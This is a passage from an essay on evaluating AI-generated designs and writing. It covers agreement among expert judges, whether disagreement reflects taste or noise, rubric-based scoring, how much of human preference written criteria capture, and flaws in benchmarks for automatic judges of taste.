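Random rankings give a W of 1/m on average, not zero. That is 0.33 for three judges and 0.20 for five. The second group of judges therefore agreed less than they would have by chance, because two of them ranked the posters in opposite orders. The average correlation between two judges' rankings, (mW − 1) / (m − 1), is more intuitive. For two of the fields, the table gives W followed by this correlation in brackets, assuming five judges.

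| Stage | Advertising images | Landing pages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring ideas | 0.345 (0.18) | 0.484 (0.36) |
| Mockup | 0.436 (0.30) | 0.293 (0.12) |
| Final edits | 0.549 (0.44) | 0.333 (0.17) |

Judges' agreement on advertising images rose at each stage, which Hopkins and colleagues attribute to a growing focus on things people can check, such as typography and contrast. On landing pages, judges agreed most at the start, when one result often stood out. By the final stage, all four models produced pages that worked, and judges increasingly explained their choices by personal preference. But varied rankings don't show that those preferences were strong, because rankings of four about equally good pages would also vary a lot if judges were almost guessing.

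The paper gives two sets of win rates, which are easy to confuse. The first is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model won. On landing pages, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 80 percent when exploring ideas, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 69 percent at the mockup stage, and Claude led with 60 percent on final edits. The second set, in the paper's main table, appears to be the share of times that each model came first, since the four models' figures add up to 100 percent at each stage. For landing pages at the exploration stage, that table gives Claude 53 percent and Qwen 3.5 0 percent, although Qwen won 38 percent of its head-to-head comparisons.

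Hopkins and colleagues conclude that no model led all three stages in any field. This is narrowly true of the head-to-head figures, where GPT-Image-1.5 led the first two stages for advertising images and tied for first in the third. In the main table, however, Gemini 3 Image came first at all three stages for brand images. Each stage had only about six prompts per field, and the researchers didn't test how much a model's results vary when it gets the same prompt again, so some of the changes in leader may be due to chance.

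The judges' written comments give a better reason to test each stage separately. Veo 3.1's product videos won 61 percent of comparisons when the model started from scratch but only 39 percent on final edits, where judges complained that it added new elements instead of making the requested change.

### Telling taste from error

Hopkins and colleagues report that judges agreed more on prompt adherence than on visual appeal, as one would expect if the disagreement came from differences in taste. The judges' comments seem to support this. One judge found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. However, judges might also be less consistent with themselves on visual appeal, because it is a vaguer question. The comments can't rule this out, since people in the choice-blindness experiments gave equally sincere reasons for choices they had never made.

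The ratings don't settle the question either. The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, for each model at each stage in each field. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Of the 60 results, 21 are within 0.1 of zero, including 10 of the 12 for landing pages. Judges with firm but different tastes would produce results like these, as would careless judges or a model with very consistent output. If all six of a model's pages deserve a 4, the only differences left in the ratings are between judges.

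When judges disagree, asking them to rate the same designs again can show whether their tastes differ or their ratings are noisy. Suppose Ana gives a gold poster 6 out of 7 and a blue one 2, while Ben gives them 2 and 6. If both give similar ratings a week later, they have different tastes. If their ratings have changed completely, the first ones were mostly noise.

With more judges and designs, an evaluator can divide the variation in the ratings into parts. Let V_s be the variation that comes from designs everyone tends to like or dislike, V_p the variation from individual preferences that stay the same on both occasions, and V_e the variation that doesn't repeat. The personal share of taste is then

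V_p / (V_p + V_s).

If each judge rates each design only once, the evaluator can't separate V_p from V_e. The benchmark paper reports no repeat ratings, so the disagreement it found can't be divided between the two.

The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp introduced this method in 2006 to study facial attractiveness. Leder and colleagues report that he found shared and personal taste contributed about equally. They used his method to compare faces with abstract art. Ninety-five women, mostly psychology students, rated 100 men's faces and 100 abstract artworks on a seven-point scale, then rated them again a week later. Among the half who rated according to their own taste, V_s for art was 0.46, V_p was 1.34 and V_e was 0.65. Personal taste therefore made up 74 percent of V_s + V_p for art (1.34 / 1.80), compared with 36 percent for faces.

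A single round of ratings could be misleading. For the artworks, V_p and V_e add up to 1.99. Without the second round, all of this might have looked like personal taste, although about a third of it was noise. For faces, noise made up about 40 percent. Even so, a person's two ratings of the same artworks correlated at 0.71 on average, compared with about 0.2 between different people, so most of the disagreement about art was real.

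*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared people's taste in faces, landscapes, architecture and artworks. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), people rated the images and, in a separate task, pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen. In both tasks, they agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and very little about architecture or art. Vessel and colleagues found that people were about equally consistent with themselves in all four categories, so carelessness doesn't explain the low agreement on buildings and paintings. In an earlier study by Vessel and Rubin, described in *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*, people also had consistent preferences but agreed much less about abstract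 images than about pictures of the real world.

This research makes the benchmark's claim plausible by showing that people's tastes can be stable yet differ widely. But its participants said what they liked, whereas the benchmark's designers judged work for a brief, and the designers' shared training may give them more in common. The choice of designs also matters. Hönekopp warned that very similar images can exaggerate the role of personal taste, so Leder and colleagues chose images that varied widely in appeal. The benchmark's final landing pages were much more alike, with average ratings between 3.9 and 4.4.

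A future panel could have each judge repeat a random fifth of their comparisons after a week or more, with the left and right designs swapped. If judges repeat their own choices 90 percent of the time but agree with colleagues only 60 percent of the time, most of the disagreement reflects personal taste. If they repeat their choices only 60 percent of the time, the disagreement is mostly noise. Judges may remember some of their earlier answers, so a longer gap is better.

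The existing data could provide a partial check of the judges' consistency. Each judge compared all four designs in pairs, so some may have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone choosing at random would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three designs, on average. A much lower rate would show that judges had a definite order in mind, but not that they would give the same order a week later.

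Judges can disagree consistently for reasons other than taste. One who misunderstands the brief, or views every poster on a dim screen, will make the same mistake when rating the posters again. Written reasons help distinguish these errors from differences in taste. If one judge out of five writes "too dark to read," that suggests a problem with the screen, while "too sentimental for a bakery" is an opinion about the design. When the disagreement comes from taste, the evaluator should report how opinions were divided, not just the average. The bakery owner could then see which designers tend to like what she likes and give their opinions more weight.

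### Rankings, comments and revisions

In a study at Apple, *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether feedback closer to designers' normal work would be more useful. They asked 21 professional designers how they divide their working time. On average, the designers estimated that they spend 9 percent of it ranking designs and 33 percent revising them.

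The designers used four methods, in random order and for ten and a half minutes each, to give feedback on web pages generated by a language model. They chose the better of two pages, wrote comments on a page, attached comments to boxes or points they drew on a page, or edited the page directly in design software. The researchers turned every response into a pair of pages, with one preferred over the other. When designers chose between two pages, those pages formed the pair. When they edited a page, the researchers counted the edited version as preferred over the original. When they commented or drew on a page, a language model changed it as they had suggested, and the researchers counted the new version as preferred.

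Six of the researchers, all experts in how people use computers, then looked at samples of these pairs. They didn't know which page was supposed to be better or what kind of feedback it came from. The last column of the table shows how often they picked the page the designer had preferred or the one that came from the designer's feedback.

| Type of feedback | Pages or pairs covered | Agreement with researchers |
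|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two pages | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Comments attached to a drawing | 181 | 63.6% |
| Direct revisions | 64 | 76.1% |

Agreement on the rankings was 49.2 percent, about what chance would produce. Wu and colleagues conclude that giving designers more control reduces noise in the data. However, the four kinds of pairs weren't equally difficult. In the ranking task, both pages came from the same model, and the researchers had already removed the worst ones, so the two could be about equally good. In the revision task, a professional had spent several minutes trying to make one page better than the other. Agreement should be higher there even if designers are no more reliable when they revise than when they rank. The study also didn't ask designers to repeat any choices, so the 49.2 percent could reflect different tastes, careless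 choices or pairs that were equally good.

In almost a quarter of cases, an expert who saw both versions preferred the original page to the designer's revision. An evaluator who relies on one designer's edits should therefore check them with other people, ideally including the requester.

Wu and colleagues also used each type of feedback to train a reward model, which they then used to improve the page generator. In blind comparisons, the same six researchers liked the results best when the training used sketches, even though it used only 181 of them. Training on the 1,063 rankings made the generator slightly worse. These results support the case for richer feedback more directly than the agreement figures do, but the judges were members of the research team, and each pair of systems was compared only about 27 times.

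For a panel that judges finished work, the differences between comments and sketches may matter most. Comments tended to be general, such as "the screen has poor information hierarchy". Sketches produced shorter, more specific remarks, such as a request to enlarge a piece of text, and more of them per page (2.7 compared with 1.9). A bakery owner can check whether she agrees with each specific remark. Designers took almost three and a half minutes per revision but could make nearly five pairwise choices a minute. An evaluator might therefore compare many systems with pairwise choices and save revisions for the few designs that do best.

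### Standing in for the client

A panel can also decide whether a client would accept the work. *Remote Labor Index* does this with 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations, logos and games. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the brief and any files that came with it. Three trained evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result in place of the professional's version. Each gives a written reason, and the majority decides. The researchers had tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

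When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The increase came partly from better models and partly from better working methods. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client, inspected the work and sent it back for changes before any person saw it.

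The evaluators in the original study agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, but two evaluators who each approved 2.5 percent of projects at random would have agreed 95 percent of the time, because both would have rejected almost everything. The researchers had better evidence that the verdicts were sound. They checked every approval, and when two of them reassessed 50 randomly chosen projects, they found no good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. High agreement would be much stronger evidence that the evaluators were reliable if agents succeeded on 40 percent of projects, since random verdicts would then agree only about half the time. The researchers expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex.

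The early rejections also required little knowledge of the client. Evaluators found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6 percent of the agents' work and missing parts in 35.7 percent. Failures included videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, which no client would accept. As agents stop making such mistakes, the verdict will depend more on whether the client would like this logo or animation, and an evaluator standing in for the client knows much less about that.

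The evaluators who stand in for the client can see the professional's version, which shows them what the client was willing to accept. They forgive an agent's minor flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. But the client might have accepted other versions too, so an evaluator could mark down a very different logo that the client would have preferred.

The index also leaves out most of the work of finding out what the client wants. The briefs came from the freelancers who had done the jobs, so they may include details that emerged only in conversation with the client. The researchers excluded work that requires dealing with a client and told the agents not to ask questions. An agent could therefore do very well on the index but be bad at helping a bakery owner whose brief is one vague sentence.

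Evaluators must also judge as a reasonable client would, not by their own preferences. A study by Leder and colleagues suggests that this is difficult. The researchers asked half of the participants to ignore their own taste and rate each image as other people would. For abstract art, personal differences still made up 68 percent of taste, compared with 74 percent among those who rated for themselves. People had very different ideas of what others would like. They also overestimated how much others would like the artworks, giving an average rating of 3.89 out of 7, while those who rated for themselves gave 3.18. Evaluators who have a brief and a professional example should find the task easier, but they might still accept work that the real client would reject.

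Even an ideal reasonable client would lack the requester's individual preferences. The bakery owner might refuse a good poster because it resembles the one at her former business partner's shop. She also has to pay for the poster and look at it in her window for a month, while the evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project.

Organisations that test AI on their own work avoid this problem, because they are the requester. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. One of them was Claude Fable 5.2, a later version of the model that had scored 16.1 percent on the index. The tasks were different from those in the index, so this doesn't prove that requesters are stricter than stand-ins. A direct test would commission new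 projects and send each client the agent's version and the professional's version at the same time, in random order and without labels. New commissions would work better than the index's existing projects, because those clients might recognise the version they had paid for. The evaluator could then count how often clients reject work that stand-ins accept.

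## Writing taste down as criteria

A panel of professionals has to judge every new poster from scratch. With a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring work, an evaluator can decide once what matters and reuse the decision. A language model can apply the list to thousands of posters at little cost and will give similar scores next month. Anyone who disputes a score can see which criterion produced it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes systems that learn to write by having their drafts scored against criteria.

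### Turning the brief into a rubric

Language models now write many rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and marked each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The model based these criteria on a reference answer. Posters don't have reference answers, so the criteria for the bakery poster must come from the owner's brief.

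*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels each line of a rubric by whether a program can check it or a language model has to judge it. In the bakery example, some lines also need information that neither the program nor the model would normally have.

| Line | Weight | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct opening date and address | 3 | A program that reads the lettering |
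| Uses the shop's blue and white | 2 | A program that compares colours |
| Is readable from across the street | 2 | A reader who sees the poster at a small size |
| Shows everyday bread, not fancy pastries | 2 | A reader |
| Feels friendly | 2 | A reader, though readers may disagree |
| Looks different from other bakeries' posters | 1 | A reader who has seen the other posters |
| Feels like our shop | None | Only the owner |

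*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) combines yes-or-no verdicts into one score with a weighted average:

s = Σ wₖaₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of line k, and aₖ is 1 if the work satisfies that line and 0 if it doesn't. The weights here add up to 12. A poster that fails only the first line scores 9/12, or 0.75. So does a poster that has the right date but is unfriendly and looks like every other bakery's. The owner could use the second poster but not the first, so an evaluator should reject anything that fails an essential line before averaging the rest.

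Even experts apply lines such as "feels friendly" differently. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among them on creative writing, with a kappa of about 0.6. The last line is even harder to apply, because a judge who has never visited the shop can only guess. After seeing drafts that get it wrong, the owner might be able to break it into smaller lines, such as "no cartoon loaves". But as the checklists tried for the Remote Labor Index showed, her lines may still miss something, however many she writes.

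### Predicting real decisions

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure what written criteria leave out. They collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts from coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. From these they built 42 tasks, each of them to predict a decision that people had already made. The decisions came from gatekeepers, such as editors deciding whether to cover a press release, from experts picking the best of a pool, and from crowds voting. Because the judgements weren't made for the study, it avoids the empty answers people give when researchers ask about things they don't care about. It covers only texts, so it provides no direct evidence about posters.

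The researchers describe a preference for a text X as

P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X).

V is the part that programs can capture, A is what written criteria add, and T is the rest of what people share. The last term, ε, contains noise and personal preference.

They built three predictors to estimate the shared parts. The first uses only programs that a language model wrote to measure features such as paragraph structure. The second adds criteria in words, such as "no stumbles read aloud". The researchers found these criteria by having a language model compare successful and unsuccessful texts and propose what separates them. Another language model then scores each text on each criterion, and the predictor learns from past outcomes how to combine the scores. The third, called the full model, is a small language model trained directly on the texts and outcomes, so it can pick up patterns that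 nobody has named. The researchers trained it with and without the criterion scores and used whichever version did better.

The programs verify less than their name suggests. Only 17 of the 940 program checks test whether something works, and all 17 are for software. Almost all the others measure surface features such as length or paragraphing, which might predict votes on a story but don't show that it is good.

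### How much the criteria carry

Spangher and colleagues score each predictor by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose a predictor gives two popular stories 0.8 and 0.4, and two unpopular ones 0.6 and 0.2. The popular story scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a popular story with an unpopular one, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect predictor gets 1.

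One task uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a forum on Reddit where people write stories in response to a prompt and readers vote on them. The researchers counted a story as a success if its score reached 10. On 7,008 stories that the full model hadn't seen in training, programs reached an AUC of 0.609, programs plus criteria 0.665, and the full model 0.792. The full model therefore beat guessing by 0.292, which the researchers treat as the recoverable signal. The share that programs and criteria carry together is

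(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 = 57 percent.

Programs alone account for 37 percent. Spangher and colleagues call the remaining 43 percent the articulability gap, which is the shared preference that the full model can predict but the written criteria can't.

The 57 percent is a share of what the full model captures, not of everything that makes readers like a story. The full model ranks the wrong story higher in about a fifth of pairs, and the calculation leaves out whatever the model missed. A better full model would lower the percentage even if the criteria stayed the same.

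### Estimating the effect of criteria nobody has found

The gap could simply mean that the search missed some good criteria. The first eight criteria for stories gave an AUC of 0.607, and increasing the number to 144 raised it only to 0.665, so returns were falling. To estimate what was left, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. If most of the animals in today's traps have been there before, few are still uncaught. Similarly, if most newly proposed criteria repeat old ones, there is probably little left to find. The estimate is

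remaining gain ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ),

where G is the gain from the search so far and μ is the share of the latest proposals that were new. For stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, which gives a limit of about 0.009. Even with that added, the criteria would reach only 0.674.

The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. The researchers tested it by cutting off past searches early and comparing the formula's limit with what later rounds added. The limit held in 18 of 30 cases, and most of the failures came in the earliest rounds.

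In another of the paper's tests, the researchers added criteria found by three other published methods, and the AUC for stories rose by 0.038 to 0.703. That gain is about four times the supposed limit. The formula seems to estimate what the same search would find if it continued, not what a different search might find. With the extra criteria and the allowance for undiscovered ones, the AUC could reach 0.712, and the criteria would capture 73 percent of the recoverable signal. A gap would remain, but the 57 percent figure is better read as a result for one set of criteria than as a limit on what people can write down. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and an expert's rubric might do better still.

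### Where the gap is wide or narrow

The share that criteria carry varies greatly between tasks.

| Decision to predict | AUC with programs and criteria | AUC of full model | Share carried by programs and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for stories | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| How often other papers cite a paper | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Acceptance of a paper at a conference | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
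| Votes for jokes | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Which answer a programmer accepts | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Selection for a best-of list of very short stories | 0.605 | 0.593 | No gap |

Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. But criteria such as misdirection followed by a reveal predicted votes for jokes fairly well, while programs typically carried only about 30 percent of the signal in humour. Another of the strongest criteria was how likely people were to share the joke. That is close to asking the judge to predict the votes, and a designer would learn little from a similar criterion such as "people will like this poster".

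The best-of list is weaker evidence that experts can state their standards. An editor had already put all the stories on a longlist, so the differences between them were probably small, and the full model did little better than guessing. The two predictors may have performed about the same only because neither predicted the choices well.

Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be wider when more people contributed to the decision (a correlation of 0.46). One possible reason is that different groups give the same criteria different weights. The researchers tested this with posts that moderators had removed from four forums for fiction fans and writers. With one set of weights for all four forums, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.606, compared with 0.889 for the full model. With separate weights for each forum, they reached between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of what had seemed impossible to put into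 words was therefore disagreement about which criteria mattered. Separate weights didn't help in eight other tasks, including votes for stories of different genres, so differences in weights can't explain every gap. The forum result is still a good reason to ask the bakery owner for her own weights instead of using an average for all bakeries.

Some criteria also fail because the judge sees only one text at a time. When the researchers asked a language model whether each joke relied on a move that regular readers would find cheap or overused, it answered yes for 99 percent of them. It had no other jokes for comparison. The line about other bakeries' posters would have the same problem unless the judge could see those posters.

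### Choosing a favourite

An evaluator often needs to pick one draft, so the researchers also tested how often the story each predictor scored highest had been a success. For 523 prompts with both successful and unsuccessful stories, the top-scoring story was a success 66.7 percent of the time using the criteria and 72.8 percent using the full model, compared with 54.2 percent for a random pick. The criteria achieved about two thirds of the full model's improvement over chance, which may be enough for sorting rough drafts.

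Next, the researchers mixed human-written stories with stories by language models and ranked them with both predictors. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria ranked first a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue. It had top marks for escalation and payoff but zero for voice. The full model ranked first a first-person account with no dialogue, which had top marks for voice but zero for escalation and payoff. Each predictor ranked the other's top story around tenth out of 22.

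Over 852 such pools, which also included jokes and mathematics answers, the full model's top-ranked item was on average at the 71st percentile of the criteria's ranking, and the criteria's top-ranked item was at the 69th percentile of the full model's. Spangher and colleagues take this as a sign that choosing by written criteria loses unwritten preferences, while the full model's choices still satisfy most of the criteria. The paper's main text gives the two figures as 0.7 and 0.6, which makes the difference look much larger than it is. For mathematics answers, the second figure was slightly higher than the first.

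Nobody voted on the generated stories, so this test can't show which predictor picked better stories. In the larger set of story pools, ranking by the criteria put a human-written story first 74 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the full model. Only a quarter of the stories were by humans. If readers prefer the human stories, ranking by the criteria gave better choices. The researchers also didn't train a generator on either score, so they haven't shown what happens when a system is trained to satisfy a rubric.

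### Other explanations for the gap

A poor judge could make good criteria look useless. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions for the 24 strongest criteria in three tasks and tried several language models as judges. For the main judge, the new instructions raised the AUC by about 0.05 on paper acceptance but only 0.01 on stories. In two other tasks, combining the scores of seven judges raised the AUC by about 0.005. Weak judging therefore seems to explain little of the gap for stories.

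The full model might also be using clues unrelated to quality. For stories, the researchers identified 70 such features, including the density of blank lines, and removed their estimated effect from the model's predictions. Its AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above that of the criteria. But the full model stayed ahead after this correction in only three of 13 tasks. The researchers consider the correction too harsh because it also removes real differences in quality that correlate with a suspect feature, as when longer stories are better. Their objection is fair, but it leaves the gap in the other ten tasks uncertain.

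The most serious problem with the story result is timing. A predictor given only a story's posting time and place in the thread reached an AUC of 0.829, higher than the full model achieved using the story's text. Early stories get more readers and therefore more votes. Correcting for timing as well as the other features reduced the gap from 0.097 to 0.037, while comparing stories with similar places in the posting order instead reduced it by only about 30 percent. Some of the gap therefore probably reflects taste, but votes measure popularity, which depends partly on luck and exposure.

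Spangher and colleagues avoid calling the gap tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people use but can't fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins argued that some tacit knowledge belongs to groups, whose members learn the norms by taking part. The gap is wider for decisions that involve more people, which fits Collins's account. Spangher and colleagues also cite a study of food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 percent of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

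But one of their experiments suggests that much of the gap can be put into words. A language model described each story in 60 words without seeing the votes or the criteria, and the researchers trained a predictor on the descriptions alone. It reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a predictor trained on the same number of full stories. The descriptions captured 77 percent of the full stories' advantage over the criteria. They mostly reported what happened and in what style, such as a comic twist. The qualities that the criteria missed were often easy to describe in a particular story, even though nobody had turned them into a rule for all stories. An evaluator could therefore ask judges to describe each poster freely as well as score it.

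### One person's taste

All these percentages describe shared preferences. The equation puts personal preference in ε with the noise, so a predictor could capture all of V, A and T without capturing how one reader differs from the rest. That is reasonable for a study of crowds and institutions, but it leaves out much of what the bakery owner means. In the study by Leder and colleagues, personal taste outweighed shared taste for abstract art. Posters written to a brief probably leave less room for personal taste, but a rubric that captures 57 percent of a crowd's preference still might not capture 57 percent of hers.

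Written criteria might capture more of a person's taste than a study of votes would suggest, because a preference can be personal and still easy to state. If a bakery owner insists on a blue poster, few people in a crowd would care about the colour, so a study of votes would treat her preference as noise. Yet she can write it in one line, and a program can check it. Other preferences may be both personal and hard to express, such as her dislike of a poster that reminds her of her former business partner's shop. She may not recognise the reason until she sees the poster.

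An evaluator could test how much of her taste a rubric captures by having her write one and then choose between pairs of new posters without seeing their scores. The evaluator would count how often her choices match the rubric's, and how often they match those of a general rubric for bakery posters. If her rubric matches her choices no better than the general one, its personal lines add little. Like the members of a panel, she should repeat some of the choices a week later to show which preferences last. Where she consistently prefers the poster with the lower score, the evaluator can ask what she likes about it and test her answer as a new line in the rubric on posters she hasn't seen.

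## Checking an automatic judge of taste before relying on it

An automatic judge may apply a rubric or predict votes. Evaluators usually test either kind on pairs of works that people have already compared, counting how often it picks the one they preferred. A judge that does better than the 50 percent expected from guessing can predict those people's choices, but it might do so by spotting spelling mistakes, choosing the longer text or reading a file name.

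### Removing easy cues

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test of writing without such clues. Their WritingPreferenceBench contains 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese ones, including poems, stories and slogans. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic screen removed about 15 percent of them for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't very different.

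Four standard reward models, which turn a text directly into a number, picked the preferred text 52.7 percent of the time on average. Fourteen language models with no special training for the task averaged 53.9 percent. Ying and colleagues contrast these figures with the 95 percent that reward models reach on RewardBench, an older test where the better answer is often the safer or more accurate one. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing, picked the preferred text in 81.8 percent of the English pairs.

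The researchers conclude that judging taste may require reasoning in text, but 81.8 percent is the best result of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, in one language. The same model scored 73.3 percent on the Chinese pairs, and two others of its kind scored between 50 and 63 percent. The three averaged about 65 percent. Among the language models not trained as judges, those that reason at length did no better than the rest. The design and training of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B probably mattered as much as its reasoning.

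The 52.7 percent figure also needs some caution, because one of the four standard models was built for mathematics and another reached 62.6 percent on the English pairs, far more than guessing would produce over 1,200 pairs. Two of the models have identical English results in all eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The reported scores also vary widely between genres, but some genres contain few pairs. On Chinese poetry, one model scored 18.2 percent and another 81.8 percent, which would match 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11.

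Some easy cues may also remain. The preferred English texts varied three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so a judge could gain some accuracy by choosing any unusually long text. Testing a judge that chooses by length alone would show how much.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) had more success with stories from r/WritingPrompts, the forum that Spangher and colleagues also studied. Its 2,480 test pairs come from stories posted since 2023, and its 43,827 training pairs come from older ones. In every pair, the winning story had clearly more votes despite being posted later, so it hadn't won by reaching readers first. Winners were longer in 65 percent of the pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

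A reward model trained on these pairs agreed with the votes 78 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Controlling for posting time and story length made a large difference. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the control for posting time reached only 65 percent on the same test. Another, trained on about a million pairs without the control for length, reached 70 percent and mostly chose the longer story. Training a judge to give reasons before naming the better story lowered accuracy to 72 percent, from about 78 percent for one that only named the story.

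Fein and colleagues then tried their reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the stories the reward model had scored highest and lowest for each prompt. They chose the highest-scoring story 57 percent of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with people no more often than chance. The reward model would probably agree with people even less on two stories picked at random, since these pairs were the extremes of 64.

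The two tests differ in several ways.

| | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 20 language models | Forum users |
| Source of the preferences | Trained annotators scoring creative quality | Votes by forum readers |
| What the researchers controlled | Grammar, facts, following the prompt, large differences in length | Posting time, small differences in votes, length |
| Scorers tested | Existing models | Existing models, and new ones trained on the forum's earlier votes |

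A scorer trained on a forum's old votes and tested on its new ones only has to learn that forum's taste. The reward models that scored 52.7 percent had to predict what a few annotators would find creative, without training on those annotators' earlier judgments. Within *LitBench*, the same scorer fell from 78 to 57 percent when the writers and raters changed, which shows how much this can matter. An evaluator should test a judge on the kind of work it will score, with people like those it will stand in for. A judge that predicts votes on posters by human designers might be little help in choosing between four AI drafts for the bakery.

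The labels used to check a judge can match something easier to detect than the quality being judged. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four automatic measures of creativity on examples labelled creative or uncreative. The 150 stories labelled creative were all written by people and the 150 labelled uncreative were all written by language models, so a program that only detected AI writing could have scored perfectly. One measure, the Creativity Index, calculates how much of a text's wording doesn't already appear on the web. It separated the two sets of stories well, averaging 0.72 for the human ones and 0.53 for the others. But it gave nearly the same score to unconventional solutions to practical problems (0.76) as to conventional ones (0.75), and gave 0.71 to both accepted and rejected research papers. Its scores for the stories may therefore reflect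 who wrote them rather than how creative they were.

### Controlling the presentation

A test can also give away its answers through the way it presents the works. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, found this problem in their own test, TasteBench, which contains 250 pairs of visual, brand, book and technical designs. Three experts chose the better design in each pair. Their preferred design came first in 95.6 percent of the pairs, so a rule that always picked the first one would get that score. A rule that looked for a telltale word in the file names scored 91.2 percent.

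These are flaws in how the researchers built the test, not biases they measured in any model. They shuffled the order before testing five models, which scored between 94.8 and 97.2 percent. If they hadn't, a program could have matched Claude Sonnet 5's score without opening any pictures.

Models can also favour an option because of its position, so Fein and colleagues gave the untrained judges each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The average can still make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge recognises the better poster in 60 of 100 pairs and picks whichever comes first in the other 40. It gets 100 right when the better poster always comes first and 60 right when it always comes second, for an average of 80 percent. But its verdict depends only on the order in 40 pairs, and an evaluator should report that number alongside the average.

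Another simple check is to ask the judge the same question several times. Lu and colleagues found that a language-model judge gave consistent verdicts across three runs only 40 percent of the time, and that small changes to its instructions could alter the result. Evaluators can make a judge's verdicts repeatable by turning off the randomness in its answers, but this won't make it less sensitive to wording, so they also need to try a few versions of the instructions.

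Presentation is harder to control when the works come from different places. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six image generators with 100 award-winning posters from a competition for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 303 award-winning works from the international ADC awards. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, worked out a brief for each design, and every generator produced a picture for each brief. The same model then scored all the pictures on five qualities without being told where they came from.

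| | Posters, out of 100 | ADC works, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Award-winning designs | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| ArtArk | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| Other five generators | 72.4 to 75.8 | 72.6 to 79.7 |

ArtArk was the only generator that scored higher than the award winners overall. Its lead on the ADC works was very small, with a higher score than the winner on 148 briefs and a lower one on 141. All six generators scored below the winners for originality in both sets. The researchers made originality 30 percent of the total score, and ArtArk would fall behind the winners if that weight were more than about 43 percent for posters or 36 percent for the ADC works.

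The comparison wasn't quite equal. Chen and colleagues told the generators to make finished posters that filled the frame, but for the winners they used the first picture on the award's website, which could be a detail or a film still. They also didn't ask any designers to check the scores. The project's code is in an account called ArtArk-AI, which suggests a connection with the generator that came first.

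The judge's taste may also differ from that of the award juries. It scored all six generators above the winning posters for visual organisation. It gave 67 points to one winner, a poster for a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal, and more to each of the six generated versions. Every generator may have outdone a poster that professionals had picked as one of the year's best, but the judge might favour tidier layouts. The originality result is more believable, because the generators fell short there even though the judge scored their layouts higher.

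None of the poster scores measures intent fulfilment, or even prompt adherence. Because the researchers had reconstructed the briefs, they told the judge not to penalise posters for departing from them. That was fair to the original designers, but under the same instructions a poster for a bakery's opening could score well without mentioning the opening.

### Asking for something unpopular

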